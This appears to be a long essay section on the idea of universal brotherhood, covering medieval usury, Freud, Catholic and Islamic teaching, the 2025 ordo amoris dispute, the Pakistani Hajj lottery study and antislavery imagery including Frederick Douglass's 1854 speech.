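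Thomas Aquinas, the leading theologian of the thirteenth century, fits the middle stage well. Aquinas, in *Aquinas on Usury*, says that "we ought to regard every man as a neighbour and a brother", so charging anyone interest is wrong. He thought God had let the Jews charge foreigners only to prevent something worse, which was that greed would lead them to charge one another. (Gray and Allison both place Aquinas among those who took "my brothers" in Matthew 25 to mean Christians, so the word apparently had a different reach for him in different passages.)

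But Aquinas had another argument against interest, which doesn't mention brothers. A person uses wine by drinking it, so a merchant who sold wine and then charged extra for drinking it would be selling the same thing twice. Money is similar, because people use it by spending it. A house is different, since a tenant can live in it and give it back, so the owner may charge rent. If this argument works, interest is unjust whether or not the borrower is a brother. It isn't clear how much of the medieval ban was due to brotherhood and how much to this theory of money.

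In a letter of 1545, quoted in Szendy's *Usury*, the reformer John Calvin rejected the old maxim that money does not beget money. In Nelson's view, this opened the way to treating everyone as an outsider.

### Objections to Nelson

Historians have questioned each stage of this account. *Tribal* brotherhood may be the wrong starting point. If Issler is right, the law separated the poor from merchants. *The Economy of Deuteronomy’s Core* describes the brotherhood in Deuteronomy as something like a guild that included both Edomites and Israelites, which would make it closer to kinship by role than by descent.

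Calvin's position was also less stark than Nelson's term "otherhood" suggests. He allowed interest only under several conditions, including that lenders not take it from the poor or become so keen on gain that they neglected their poor brothers. The writer Lewis Hyde told a story much like Nelson's, in which Christians first extended the circle of gift-giving without limit and the Reformation then shrank it until, by Calvin's time, it lay within each private soul. *Usury and Brotherhood*, a review in First Things, calls this unfair to Calvin. But Brett, in *Usury*, sees the beginnings of a secular economics in Calvin's distinction between usury and interest, which supports Nelson's view of the direction of change.

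The most damaging objection is that Catholics ended up in much the same place without Calvin. Suppose a man has 100 coins that would earn him 8 in a trading partnership. Aquinas let him take the 8 if he invested, because an investor still owns his money and may lose it. If the man lent the coins to a neighbour instead, Aquinas said he could ask for only the 100 back. Later followers of Aquinas let lenders claim the gain they had forgone, under the name *lucrum cessans*. Advent (2024), in *Usury and Interest*, traces how they developed this claim into a universal right to charge interest, given the proper intention. Once most people with savings could invest them profitably, an interest-free loan meant giving up income for nearly every lender, and this probably explains more of the change than any new idea about who was a brother.

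Nelson was also writing about doctrine, which lenders didn't always follow. Some medieval monasteries charged interest. A lender could also obey the ban by not lending at all, since Aquinas accepted that people are not always bound to lend. A poor stranger regarded as a brother could therefore be left without a loan, even though he might have preferred to borrow at 10 percent interest.

So the rule on interest only partly supports Nelson's thesis. Lenders stopped treating fellow believers as a special class, and calling someone "brother" no longer implied a duty to lend to him without interest. But people still make interest-free loans to their actual brothers, so the duty seems to have weakened only for metaphorical ones.

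### Freud on universal love

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, made two complaints about Christian love in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930). One resembles Aristotle's complaint about Plato. Freud says that the people close to him value his love, and that he wrongs them if he puts a stranger on their level. He adds that if he must love the stranger merely as another inhabitant of the earth, like an earthworm or a grass snake, the stranger will get little of his love.

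Freud's other, more serious complaint starts from his belief that people have an instinct for aggression, which civilization has to direct somewhere. A large group can live together in love as long as there are outsiders left to attack. Once Paul had founded the Christian community on universal love, Freud concluded, extreme intolerance towards everyone outside it was inevitable. The Romans, who had not founded their state on love, were fairly tolerant in religion. In this report's terms, Freud predicts that a family that claims to include everyone will produce a harsh boundary shift.

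Christian history contains many examples of the intolerance Freud described. Within a century of the first Christian emperor, the state had banned pagan sacrifice, and in 1096 crusaders massacred Jews in the Rhineland on their way to Jerusalem. But the evidence for Freud's claim that this intolerance was inevitable is much weaker. Christians spent nearly three centuries as a minority whom the generally tolerant Romans sometimes killed. Around 362, the emperor Julian, who was trying to revive pagan worship, complained that Christians supported the pagan poor as well as their own. He was scolding his own priests and may have exaggerated, but he had no reason to flatter the Christians. Christians began persecuting others on a large scale after they gained control of an empire, so power contributed at least as much to their intolerance as the ideal of universal love did.

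Paul's instructions don't fit the theory either. He told the Corinthians not to eat with anyone who called himself a brother and lived immorally, but said that judging outsiders was none of his business. Medieval Christians burned heretics, most of whom were baptised. In these cases Christians were harshest to other Christians. A better explanation may be that people who believe in a single truth find it hardest to forgive those who have known it and left.

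Freud's view is hard to disprove, because if a loving group turned out to be peaceful, he could always look for another outlet for its aggression. He thought that neighbouring peoples, such as the English and the Scots, let off some of their aggression by making fun of each other. The American and Chinese surveys of moral concern count slightly against him, because they found no rivalry between love of family and concern for outsiders. But they measured love of family, not of fellow believers, and a low rating for foreigners isn't the same as wanting to hurt them. A real test would take similar believers, give a random selection of them a stronger experience of brotherhood, and then compare the two groups' views of outsiders. There is no such test in the historical record, although a lottery for places on the Muslim pilgrimage came close.

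### *Fratelli tutti*

Pope Francis gave the fullest recent Catholic account of universal brotherhood in his encyclical *Fratelli tutti* (2020). The title, which means "brothers all", comes from Francis of Assisi, who was addressing the friars of his own order. The Pope applied the words to all humanity, and he also took "the least of these my brothers" to include every abandoned or excluded person. Both phrases probably had a narrower meaning originally.

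The encyclical bases fraternity on descent from one God. It draws on a document on human fraternity that the Pope had signed with a leading Muslim scholar the year before. Francis quotes his predecessor Benedict XVI, who held that reason can show people that they are equal and help them live together, but can't by itself make them brothers. Benedict's view is nearly the reverse of the Stoic one, in which reason takes people beyond ties of blood. It also leaves an atheist with good grounds for respecting strangers but, according to the Pope, no solid reason to call them family.

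Francis turns to the Samaritan for practical guidance, treating kinship as a role people take on. He says that Jesus tells people to become neighbours to whoever needs them, rather than to work out who is close enough to count as one. Francis also defends local attachments, arguing that people can be open to other countries only if they love their own, much as Aristotle thought that nobody could be generous without property.

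### The 2025 dispute over the order of love

*Ordo amoris*, Latin for "the order of love", is an old Christian idea about whom to love and how much. It entered American politics in late January 2025, when Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, discussed immigration on Fox News. According to Word on Fire (2025), a Catholic media organisation, Vance said that an American's compassion "belongs first to your fellow citizens", but that this didn't mean hating foreigners. He called it a very Christian concept that people love their family, then their neighbour, community and fellow citizens, and after that can focus on the rest of the world.

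Rory Stewart, a former British government minister, called JD Vance's view of the order of love "less Christian and more pagan tribal", according to Evangelicals Now's *JD Vance, Rory Stewart and the order of love* (2025). Vance told his critics to "just google 'ordo amoris'" and said the idea was basic common sense (Newsday, 2025). National Catholic Reporter's *JD Vance is wrong* (2025) argued that Jesus doesn't ask anyone to rank their love for others. Cardinal Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV three months later, shared that article on social media.

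Vance's defenders appealed to tradition. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance is Right About the ‘Ordo Amoris’* (2025) said that Christians have consistently taught people to love those near them more fervently. The American Spectator's *The Vice President and the ‘Ordo Amoris’* (2025) cited Aquinas for the view that charity is hierarchical. Among the critics, the theologian Stephen J. Pope objected in *The problem with JD Vance’s theology of ‘ordo amoris’* (2025) that Vance was using the idea to justify cancelling or suspending almost all American foreign aid.

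The defenders are right that the tradition allows partiality, but it allows more than one kind. Augustine, writing around AD 400, said that people should love everyone equally but, since nobody can help everyone, should help those whom circumstances have brought closest to them. This is close to what the Mohist Yi Zhi told Mencius. Aquinas thought equal love unreasonable and, like the Confucian Cheng Yi, held that the love itself should be stronger for some people than for others. Vance's remarks are closer to Aquinas's view than to Augustine's.

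However, Aquinas added two qualifications that a simple list from family to world leaves out. First, the order depends on the matter: relatives come first in family matters, fellow citizens in civic ones and fellow soldiers in war. Second, need can change the order. He wrote that a person should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before his own father, if his father's need is less urgent.

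Much therefore depends on what "first" means. Suppose a father has one meal to give away, which would do his well-fed son 1 unit of good and a starving stranger 50. If he counts his son's good ten times as heavily, the son's claim comes to 10 and the stranger's to 50, so the stranger gets the meal. If the son has strict priority, the stranger must wait until the son wants nothing more. Aquinas's exception for extreme need fits the weighting. Vance's "after that" sounds more like strict priority, although it may be unfair to rely on his exact wording in a television interview.

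On 10 February Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops about the government's programme of mass deportations. According to the Jesuit magazine America (2025), part of the letter appeared to be a reply to Vance. A Vatican source told the magazine that the letter had been in preparation for at least ten days, so the drafting began around the time of the interview or earlier. In the *Letter of the Holy Father to the bishops of the United States* (2025), Francis denies that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He says that people discover the true order of love by meditating on the Good Samaritan, and that it builds "a fraternity open to all, without exception".

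This seems to reject Hierocles' circles, and Vance's, outright, but Francis also accepts that a country may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration. He objects when it does so through "the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others". A Thomist could agree with nearly all of this, because giving citizens more help than foreigners is different from harming foreigners to benefit citizens. Cancelling foreign aid is one of the harder cases. It withdraws help, but people who had relied on it may die, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether that counts as sacrificing them.

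Vance's appeal to family and Francis's appeal to the Good Samaritan both leave such cases unresolved. Nearly all of the more than 300 million Americans are strangers to Vance, so love of family can't by itself explain why they should come before Mexicans. He needs something like Aquinas's point about civic matters, by which a government has special duties to its citizens without treating them as relatives. Francis has a similar difficulty because the Samaritan came across a wounded man on the road and had no one else to look after at the time.

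## Brotherhood in Islam and the pilgrimage lottery study

The forty-ninth chapter of the Qur'an describes kinship in two ways. In verse 10, God tells Muslims that believers are brothers and that they should make peace between brothers who quarrel. In verse 13, he tells all humanity that he created them from one male and one female and made them into peoples and tribes so that they could get to know one another. He adds that the noblest among them is the most righteous.

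Commentators have generally read the brotherhood in verse 10 as brotherhood among Muslims. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century scholar from Damascus, interprets it as "brothers in Islam" in a passage that QuranHadits reproduces in *Al-Qur'an Surah Al-Hujurat Verse 10*. He adds Muhammad's saying that a Muslim neither wrongs nor forsakes his brother Muslim. The twentieth-century writer Abul A'la Maududi found a "universal brotherhood" in the verse, but Quran4Ever's copy of his commentary shows that he meant all the Muslims of the world.

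Verse 13 covers everyone but doesn't contain the word "brother". In Ibn Kathir's *Tafsir*, its main lesson is that nobody can boast about his family, because everybody descends from Adam and Eve. Ibn Kathir quotes Muhammad as saying, on the day he took Mecca, that God had ended the Arabs' old pride in their forefathers. Plato gave his citizens a common mother but still sorted them into gold, silver and brass, whereas here common descent removes a reason for ranking people. Several scholars concluded from the verse that a bride and groom had to meet the requirement of religion but didn't need to be of similar standing.

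Some modern Muslims read the two verses together and extend the word "brother" to everyone. *That you may Know One Another*, a commentary by the American Muslim group MAS DC, describes Muslims and non-Muslims as "brothers in humanity" through their father Adam.

In a well-known line from a letter attributed to Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, he tells Malik al-Ashtar, whom he had appointed governor of Egypt, to treat his subjects mercifully because each of them is either his brother in faith or his equal in creation. The letter comes from a collection that a Shia scholar compiled more than three centuries after Ali's death in 661, and historians disagree about how much of it goes back to him. The line gives non-Muslim subjects a claim to mercy without calling them brothers. This avoids the difficulty that kinship metaphors create for universalism, because the claim does not depend on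 being family. But Ali was telling a ruler how to govern, and a governor can show mercy while enforcing unequal laws.

### The paired brothers of Medina

In 622 Muhammad's followers left Mecca for Medina, and many arrived with nothing. According to a column on the Qur'an in Arab News, so many Muslims in Medina wanted to host the newcomers that they drew lots for them. Muhammad then paired migrants with Medinans and declared each pair brothers. They owed each other the support that relatives owed, and their inheritance rights overrode those of blood relatives.

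In one famous report, a Medinan called Sa'd ibn al-Rabi offered his new brother, Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf, half his property and said he would divorce one of his two wives so that Abd al-Rahman could marry her. Abd al-Rahman thanked him and asked the way to the market, where he started trading in butter and dried curd. Muslims wrote these stories down long after the events, and probably preserved the most generous ones.

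The pairing is an unusually clear case of kinship by role. Aristotle's objection to Plato doesn't apply to it, because a migrant had one named brother, who couldn't assume that a thousand others would look after him. But an inheritance is a fixed total, so if a host left 60 date palms, every palm that went to his new brother was one that his cousins didn't get.

The arrangement lasted only a few years. Once the migrants could earn a living, verse 6 of the Qur'an's thirty-third chapter gave blood relatives the stronger claim again, while telling believers to go on being kind to their friends. The Arab News columnist argues that a society can ask for exceptional sacrifices in an emergency but otherwise needs to rely on what people will ordinarily give. This is a sensible account of why the heaviest duty, inheritance, had to end, while Muslims kept the word "brother" and the moral bond.

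The same chapter also warns more generally about family words. Arab husbands sometimes told a wife she was to them like their mother's back, which ended the marriage but left her unable to marry anyone else. Other men gave adopted sons their own family name. Verse 4 says both are only words from people's mouths, which make nobody a mother or a son. The chapter seems to object to using kinship metaphors to change what a wife or child is legally owed. It can't be objecting to all such metaphors, because two verses later it calls Muhammad's wives the believers' mothers.

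### Pakistan's lottery for the Hajj

The Hajj is the pilgrimage to Mecca that every Muslim who can afford it must make once. More than two million people perform it together over five days, the men in identical white sheets. The American activist Malcolm X wrote from Mecca in 1964 that he had found "a spirit of unity and brotherhood" between white and non-white pilgrims that he had thought impossible. Others have worried that such unity could lead to hostility toward outsiders, as Freud would have expected. British intelligence began monitoring pilgrims after it emerged that some of the men who bombed London's transport system in July 2005 had been on the Hajj.

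Comparing pilgrims with people who stay at home can't settle this, because people who choose to go may already be different. Malcolm X had just left one religious movement for another, and might have changed his mind without the pilgrimage. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) avoids this problem by comparing winners and losers of a lottery in Pakistan. Saudi Arabia limits the number of pilgrims from each country, and Pakistan's government gives out most of its share by lottery. For the Hajj of January 2006, 134,948 people entered and 59 percent won. Everyone who entered wanted to go, so luck was the only systematic difference between winners and losers. In the records, age, sex, education and marital status did not predict who won, which is consistent with a fair draw.

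A few people didn't follow the result. About 99 percent of the winners went, but so did 11 percent of the losers, mostly through private tour operators or special quotas. A simple comparison of winners and losers would therefore understate the effect of going. The correction is roughly

effect of the Hajj = (winners' average − losers' average) / (0.99 − 0.11)

If 50 percent of winners and 41.2 percent of losers agreed with a statement, the 8.8-point gap would mean that going on the Hajj raised agreement by 10 points. This is the effect on people who went only because they won. Applicants entered in parties of up to 20, so the researchers also compared people in parties of similar size who had applied for the same departure city and type of housing.

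Interviewers reached 1,605 applicants five to eight months after the Hajj. All were Sunni Muslims from nine districts in and around the province of Punjab. About half were women, the average age was 55, and 40 percent couldn't read. The design's weakest point is the difference in completion rates: interviewers completed 66.5 percent of their attempts with lottery winners but only 60.0 percent with losers, who were harder to find and refused more often. If the missing losers were unusually tolerant, the study would overstate the Hajj's benefits. But the winners and losers interviewed had similar backgrounds, and the results barely changed when the researchers dropped the places where completion rates differed most.

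### What changed in the pilgrims

Clingingsmith and colleagues grouped related questions into indices and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.15 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

Pilgrims' views of people from other countries improved by 0.15. Pilgrims also became more likely to think that other sects, ethnic groups and religions were equal to their own (0.13), and that these groups could live together in harmony (0.13). An index of peaceful attitudes rose by 0.11. These effects are modest, but they come from a single trip and were measured months later, in people who were mostly past middle age.

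The table shows the individual answers, which are easier to picture. Its last column is the comparison group's figure plus the estimated effect of the Hajj.

| Answer | Comparison group | With the Hajj |
|---|---|---|
| People of a different religion are equal to one's own people | 38.9% | 47.3% |
| People of different religions can live in harmony | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| Frequently prays in a mosque of another school of Islam | 4.9% | 8.3% |
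| Women are spiritually better than men | 11.1% | 16.8% |
| Girls should attend school | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Osama bin Laden's goals are wrong | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| Peace with India is important | 91.3% | 95.7% |

(The rise in belief in religious harmony could be chance, at odds of about 1 in 14 if the Hajj really had no effect. Fewer than half of those interviewed answered the question about bin Laden.)

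Views of women changed by similar amounts. Pilgrims rated women's qualities higher relative to men's (0.12) and became more supportive of girls' education (0.09) and women's careers (0.12). Men changed at least as much as women on most of these questions. But pilgrims became no more willing to question men's authority at home or unequal shares of inheritance. Women also reported more distress after the pilgrimage, perhaps because of illness and injury on the journey, or because they had seen women from other countries living with fewer restrictions.

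Of the three kinds of outsider in the equality index, people of a different religion gained the most. Under a boundary shift, pilgrims would have grown closer to foreign Muslims while their opinion of other religions stayed the same or fell. This result is the best evidence so far against Freud's prediction, and it fits extension.

The extension to non-Muslims looks rather limited, however. Pilgrims did not come to like Europeans any better, and they were as likely as other applicants to believe that Westerners or Jews were involved in the attacks of September 2001 and July 2005. They seem to have become more willing to accept in principle that other religions are equal, but no warmer towards particular non-Muslims they had heard about.

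Nor did the survey ask people to give anything up. Pilgrims might also have learned what a good pilgrim is supposed to say, or have felt that their new religious standing let them voice opinions they had long held. Clingingsmith and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves, for bin Laden in particular. And nobody measured whether pilgrims cared less about their families, so the study can't detect dilution. (Reports of occasional marital disagreements did rise by 10 percentage points, from 15 percent, but this probably has more to do with changed views of women than with loving one's spouse less.)

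### Ritual, company or words

Lottery winners experienced the prayers, white clothes, foreign crowds, physical hardship and about 40 days away from home, along with whatever preachers said about brotherhood. The study therefore shows that the pilgrimage as a whole had an effect, but not how much each part contributed.

Clingingsmith and colleagues think that meeting Muslims from other countries probably mattered most. Pilgrims' opinion of Indonesians, the largest group of foreign visitors, improved by 0.32 standard deviations, more than their opinion of any other nationality. Their opinion of their Saudi hosts improved by only 0.14. One older woman remembered that Indonesians made room for her to walk and that one gave her Vicks VapoRub when she had flu. Pilgrims who travelled in small parties had more chance to mix, and their views of foreigners improved by about 0.14 more than those of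 pilgrims in large parties. Pilgrims also learned more about the variety of practice within Islam, but their knowledge of its formal doctrines didn't measurably improve and their social position at home didn't change.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The lottery did not assign people to small parties, although bank staff often did. The difference between small and large parties could also be due to chance. And contact can't directly explain the most interesting result, because non-Muslims may not enter Mecca. Pilgrims must have applied what they learned about foreign Muslims to non-Muslims, who weren't there.

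The lottery's losers were devout enough to save for years for the trip, and had surely heard all their lives that Muslims are brothers. Their attitudes still differed from the winners', so the Hajj added something that the language of brotherhood alone had not. That language may still have helped pilgrims make sense of what they saw, but testing this would require sending some people on a similar journey without that language.

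Clingingsmith and colleagues also take seriously a less flattering explanation, that pilgrims may simply move towards the views of the average pilgrim. Surveys they cite found that 24 percent of Pakistanis thought university mattered more for men than for women, compared with 17 percent of Indonesians and 62 percent of Saudis. Moving towards the average could make a Pakistani more liberal about women and a pilgrim from a more liberal country less so. The Hajj would then make Muslims more alike, and whether it widened anyone's concern would depend on the views they started with.

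Later research with weaker designs supports parts of this account. Alexseev (2019), in a chapter of *Russia Islamic Diplomacy*, describes discussion groups that he and Sufian Zhemukhov held in Russia's North Caucasus in 2010, with 12 former pilgrims and 16 devout Muslims who hoped to go. Those who had not yet gone spent 68 percent of their time discussing the need for uniform belief and behaviour, such as how to dress and whether to shave. The former pilgrims spent 14 percent of their time on this and talked mostly about Mecca and the variety of people there.

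Zhemukhov had joined the Hajj himself and watched younger men in his group struggle with the sight of clean-shaven Turks. The men believed that Islam required beards, so either the Turks weren't proper Muslims or God allowed something in his holiest place that they had thought forbidden. They settled on the second explanation. This suggests how ritual and company could work together, since seeing the same Turks at an airport would not have shown the men what God allows. But these pilgrims were not chosen by lottery, and 28 people is a small sample.

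Alnabulsi, Drury and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the impact of the Hajj*, surveyed 1,176 pilgrims while they were still in Mecca. Those who saw more cooperation around them identified more with the crowd, and those who identified more with the crowd had more positive views of other groups, including non-Muslims. They also felt more strongly Muslim. The survey can't show which of these came first, and a generous person might well notice more cooperation.

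Two interview studies give the idea of brotherhood a larger role. *Shared identity at the Muslim pilgrimage of the Hajj*, a thesis, reports that people set out expecting to share an identity with the other pilgrims. The 40 people interviewed for *Perceiving people as a group* (2026) tended to interpret differences of language and custom in ways that protected that sense of unity. So a pilgrim who believes the man pushing past him is a brother may look for a kind explanation. This is plausible, and it would help explain why the crowding and predatory taxi drivers that Alexseev's pilgrims complained about bitterly didn't put them off foreigners altogether.

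Clingingsmith and colleagues point out that several other countries give out Hajj places by lottery. Repeating the study in a country with more liberal views of women would be a good test of whether pilgrims just move towards the average. Their survey can't show whether the effects lasted beyond eight months.

### The 2019 Document on Human Fraternity

On 4 February 2019, Pope Francis and Ahmad al-Tayyeb signed *A Document on Human Fraternity for World Peace and Living Together* (2019) in Abu Dhabi. Al-Tayyeb is the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university that many Sunnis regard as their leading centre of learning. The two men call all human beings brothers and sisters. This goes further than verse 10 and uses a family word, which verse 13 does not.

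The signatories base brotherhood on creation, saying that God made all people equal in rights, duties and dignity and called them to live together as brothers and sisters. Francis usually based fraternity on God as the father of everyone, but neither "father" nor Adam appears in the text. Muslims generally don't call God a father, and the Qur'an rebukes Jews and Christians for claiming to be his children. In the signatories' account, people share a maker but no named parent, which is a weaker sort of descent. The signatories also make brotherhood something closer to a role, since people are called to live as brothers and can fail to do so.

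They attach specific demands to it. Everyone, especially the rich, has a duty to help the poor. Nobody may force a religion on anyone or use God's name to justify killing. States should give all citizens equal rights and stop using the word "minorities" in a way that makes people feel inferior. The signatories also want to change laws that keep women from enjoying their rights. Near the end, they ask schools to raise defenders of "the least of our brothers and sisters", which puts the wide reading of Matthew 25 into a text signed by a Muslim scholar.

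Francis and al-Tayyeb are less welcoming to some people. They blame the world's crises partly on a loss of religious values and list atheism and agnosticism among the forms of extremism, though in their closing lines they invite non-believers to reconcile with believers. They call for protecting places of worship, naming synagogues, churches and mosques but not Hindu or Buddhist temples. They affirm freedom of belief but don't mention people who leave a religion, whom several Muslim-majority countries punish. A person who leaves Islam goes from being a brother in faith to being only an equal in creation, and this case would have been a harder test of the principle than the ones they chose.

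Francis told the Vatican's council for interreligious dialogue to spread the text throughout the Church, according to the Roman Catholic Diocese of Saskatoon's *Pope Francis and Grand Imam of Al-Azhar together sign document on human fraternity* (2019). A Higher Committee of Human Fraternity began work in August 2019, and an annual prize followed. In December 2020 the United Nations made 4 February the International Day of Human Fraternity. The Abrahamic Family House, which has a mosque, a church and a synagogue on one site, opened in Abu Dhabi in 2023.

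Catholic critics objected mainly to the statement that God wills the diversity of religion, colour, sex, race and language. Athanasius Schneider, a bishop in Kazakhstan, thought this made Christianity one option among several. Francis explained that God permits many religions without necessarily approving of them all. This explanation is a little awkward because the same statement includes sex, and the Church believes that God intended there to be two sexes.

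Human rights groups were more troubled by the hosts. The United Arab Emirates had declared 2019 its Year of Tolerance while imprisoning the activist Ahmed Mansoor for his online posts and taking part in the war in Yemen. The signatories condemn war and oppression in general but name no government. They might reply that a text naming governments would never have had both signatures. But a ruler can sponsor such a declaration without changing his conduct, so prizes, buildings and a day in the calendar are poor evidence of its effect. Researchers could get better evidence from the schools that the signatories asked to teach the Document. They could randomly assign some classes to study it and others to study a text on tolerance without the family words, then compare how much pupils in each group gave to a child of another religion or of none.

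## The antislavery motto "Am I not a man and a brother?" and the "spirit of brotherhood" in the Universal Declaration

In 1787 campaigners in London formed a committee to end the British slave trade, and some of its members designed a seal. The seal shows an African man in chains, kneeling with his hands raised, and the motto "Am I not a man and a brother?" Preachers and rulers usually tell people whom to treat as family. Here the outsider seems to claim kinship for himself, although British campaigners wrote his words.

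The potter Josiah Wedgwood joined the committee that August, and by the end of the year his firm was copying the seal onto small stoneware medallions, according to Newportal's *Anti-Slavery Medallion*. William Hackwood, a sculptor at the firm, modelled the figure, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Slave Emancipation Society medallion*. Workers slipped the medallions into the kilns whenever there was space, and nobody knows how many they made, according to Bristol Museums' *Abolition medallion*. Wedgwood gave away thousands at his own expense. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson, quoted in Abolition Seminar's *Anti-Slavery Medallion, by Josiah Wedgwood, 1787*, remembered men setting them in gold on the lids of snuff-boxes and women wearing them in bracelets and as hairpins. In February 1788 Wedgwood sent some to Benjamin Franklin in Pennsylvania, who replied that the image might do as much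 good as the best-written pamphlet.

Historians can show that the medallion was popular, but not that it changed many minds. In the winter of 1787 more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade, when few of them could have seen the medallion. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, but by then the public had also read the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, and seen a diagram of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. People who wore the medallion mostly agreed with it already, though they may have made the cause look respectable to their friends. Even if the medallion won people over, nobody can separate the effect of the word "brother" from that of the picture. The same picture of a kneeling man in chains might have been just as popular with the motto "End the slave trade".

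The committee also asked for less than its motto suggests. It campaigned only against the trade, partly because its members expected planters to treat slaves better once they couldn't buy new ones. Ending the trade would not free people already enslaved in Jamaica. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but didn't pass a law to free the roughly 800,000 people enslaved in British colonies until 1833, when it gave their owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. Paul's letter to Philemon had similarly called the slave Onesimus a brother without explicitly asking Philemon to free him.

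### Adam's descendants and the theory of separate origins

The seal's "brother" meant a relative by common descent. Most British Christians in 1787 believed that everyone descended from Adam and that God had made all nations "of one blood", in the words of the Book of Acts, so if the kneeling figure was a man, he was also a brother. This belief had not stopped Christians from buying and selling Africans for centuries. In 1680 the missionary Morgan Godwyn had to write a book to persuade English colonists that baptising Africans and Native Americans wasn't a sin.

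By the middle of the nineteenth century, a group of scientists in America was arguing that the races had separate origins and were distinct species. Its leaders were the skull collector Samuel Morton, the naturalist Louis Agassiz, the Southern surgeon Josiah Nott and the Egyptologist George Gliddon. Nott and Gliddon's *Types of Mankind*, which also claimed that Black people were permanently inferior, came out in April 1854 and sold out immediately.

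This theory was obviously useful to defenders of slavery. A Richmond newspaper, the *Examiner*, admitted that slavery was the greatest of wrongs if Black people had the same right to liberty as white people, but denied that they had it, on the ground that a Black man was not a man. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland and become America's best-known Black abolitionist, explained the theory's appeal in a speech that July, *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*. He said that people who believe races began separately with different abilities will find it plausible that each needs its own laws and institutions, and that slavery can be one of them. He thought slaveholders could also argue in a circle, because slavery kept people ignorant and its defenders then cited their ignorance to justify it.

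But many slaveholders disliked the theory of separate origins because it contradicted Genesis, and they could defend slavery without it. John Bachman, a Lutheran minister and naturalist in Charleston, argued for both common descent and slavery. Others cited the story in which Noah curses his grandson Canaan to be a servant to his brothers. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh said in 1854 that he abhorred the doctrine of *Types of Mankind*, which he thought encouraged brutal masters to treat slaves as beasts instead of as "weak, ignorant and dependent brethren". Fitzhugh may have been right that a master who believed in separate origins would be crueller. His example also shows that a man could answer yes to the question on the seal and still keep slaves.

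### Douglass's two answers

Douglass gave his speech at the graduation ceremony of Western Reserve College in Ohio, where the president, faculty and trustees had tried to get the students to withdraw their invitation. No Black person had ever been the main speaker at a major American university's graduation. Nearly three thousand people came, some hoping to see him fail.

Douglass first argued that Black people are human, noting that they speak, reason, hope, learn and improve their circumstances. Even a farmyard hen, he said, recognises the man who feeds her. Opponents often compared uneducated Black people with famous statesmen such as Daniel Webster, but Douglass pointed out that very few white men would count as human by that standard.

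Douglass then spent most of the speech arguing for common descent. He conceded that without the Bible nobody could prove either a single origin or several, and asked his audience to weigh the evidence. Some of his best points were about his opponents' bias. Morton wanted the admired ancient Egyptians to have no connection with Black Africans, yet he described them as brown, with wide rounded noses, rather thick lips and curly black hair. Douglass remarked that an American who looked like that would easily be recognised as a Negro. He also complained that illustrators set the finest European faces beside the worst African ones. He cited similarities between African languages, and argued that living conditions change how people look. A crowd of poor Irish people in Dublin had reminded him of the plantation, while he thought educated Irish people were as handsome as any in the world.

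Some of Douglass's evidence was no better than the other side's. He believed, for example, that people inherit their intellect from their mothers. But near the end he asked, "what if all this reasoning be unsound?" Even if clever men could show that Black people had a separate origin in West Africa, he said, that would not make it just to enslave them. "A diverse origin does not disprove a common nature," he said. He argued that all human beings have the same wants, which come from their common nature, so any reason for giving rights to one group is a reason for giving them to all.

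Universalism needs a reply like this one, which doesn't rest on kinship. (Because it has no premise about ancestry, people can ask whether a similar argument could ever cover AI systems.) But the argument depends on a common nature, and Douglass's opponents denied that too. In 1850 Agassiz wrote that mankind could be morally one without common ancestors, but he went on to call it mock philanthropy to assume that all races had the same abilities and so deserved the same position in society. Douglass's point about Webster answers this. If rights required equal ability, most white men would lose theirs as well, so rights must require only the ordinary human capacities he listed at the start.

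Douglass spent so long on a premise he could do without partly for religious reasons, since he thought separate origins would damage the authority of the Bible. He also thought that Black Americans would gain freedom exactly in proportion as other people recognised "the truth of human brotherhood". He based rights on human nature, but expected the idea of brotherhood to persuade people to respect them. Fitzhugh's case suggests that this expectation was too optimistic.

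Douglass was wise not to rely on ancestry alone. In 1871 Darwin predicted that the dispute over separate origins would die quietly once people accepted evolution, and he was largely right. But people went on ranking races for generations afterward, so proof of common descent alone would not have won Douglass the political argument over rights.

He did draw a firm boundary between humans and animals. He ridiculed theories that made men relatives of monkeys, and he objected to a scale of beings on which the lowest human was brother to the orangutan. This was understandable when white scientists were placing Black people near the apes. But he secured the place of some outsiders partly by insisting that others belonged to a different category. If people extended brotherhood only this far, the boundary would shift but animals would remain outside it.

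### Pity and the kneeling figure

Many people who support the seal's message dislike its picture. The man asks humbly for compassion, threatens nobody and looks as though he would be grateful for his freedom. According to Rumble Museum's *1787 Antislavery Medallion*, critics have observed that the image does not encourage solidarity with him. His question also leaves the viewer to decide whether he is a brother.

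The campaigners could reply that they had to persuade a British public and a Parliament in which enslaved people had no votes. Pity was a reasonable emotion to aim for, since it does move people. Franklin reported seeing it in the faces of friends who looked at the medallion. A standing man with a broken chain might have frightened viewers, particularly after 1791, when slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose against their masters. The motto also conflicts with the kneeling pose, because brothers don't normally kneel to each other.

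This is a good defence of the seal as a tactic in 1787, but campaigners had other ways to present the case. That same year Ottobah Cugoano, a formerly enslaved man living in London, published a book arguing that slaves had a duty to escape if they could. Pity for a kneeling man may also not last once he stands up and asks for wages or a vote. In 1876 Douglass spoke at the unveiling of a monument in Washington that shows Abraham Lincoln standing over a crouching freedman. A few days later he wrote to a newspaper that before he died he hoped to see a monument with a Black man on his feet.

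### Younger brothers and colonial rule

Brothers differ in age, so the word can also rank people. William Howard Taft, the first American civil governor of the Philippines, called Filipinos "little brown brothers" and thought they would need fifty or a hundred years of supervision before they could govern themselves. Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in what is now Gabon, said that he was the African's brother, but his elder brother. Both men called the people they were talking about family, and used that tie to explain why they themselves should be in charge.

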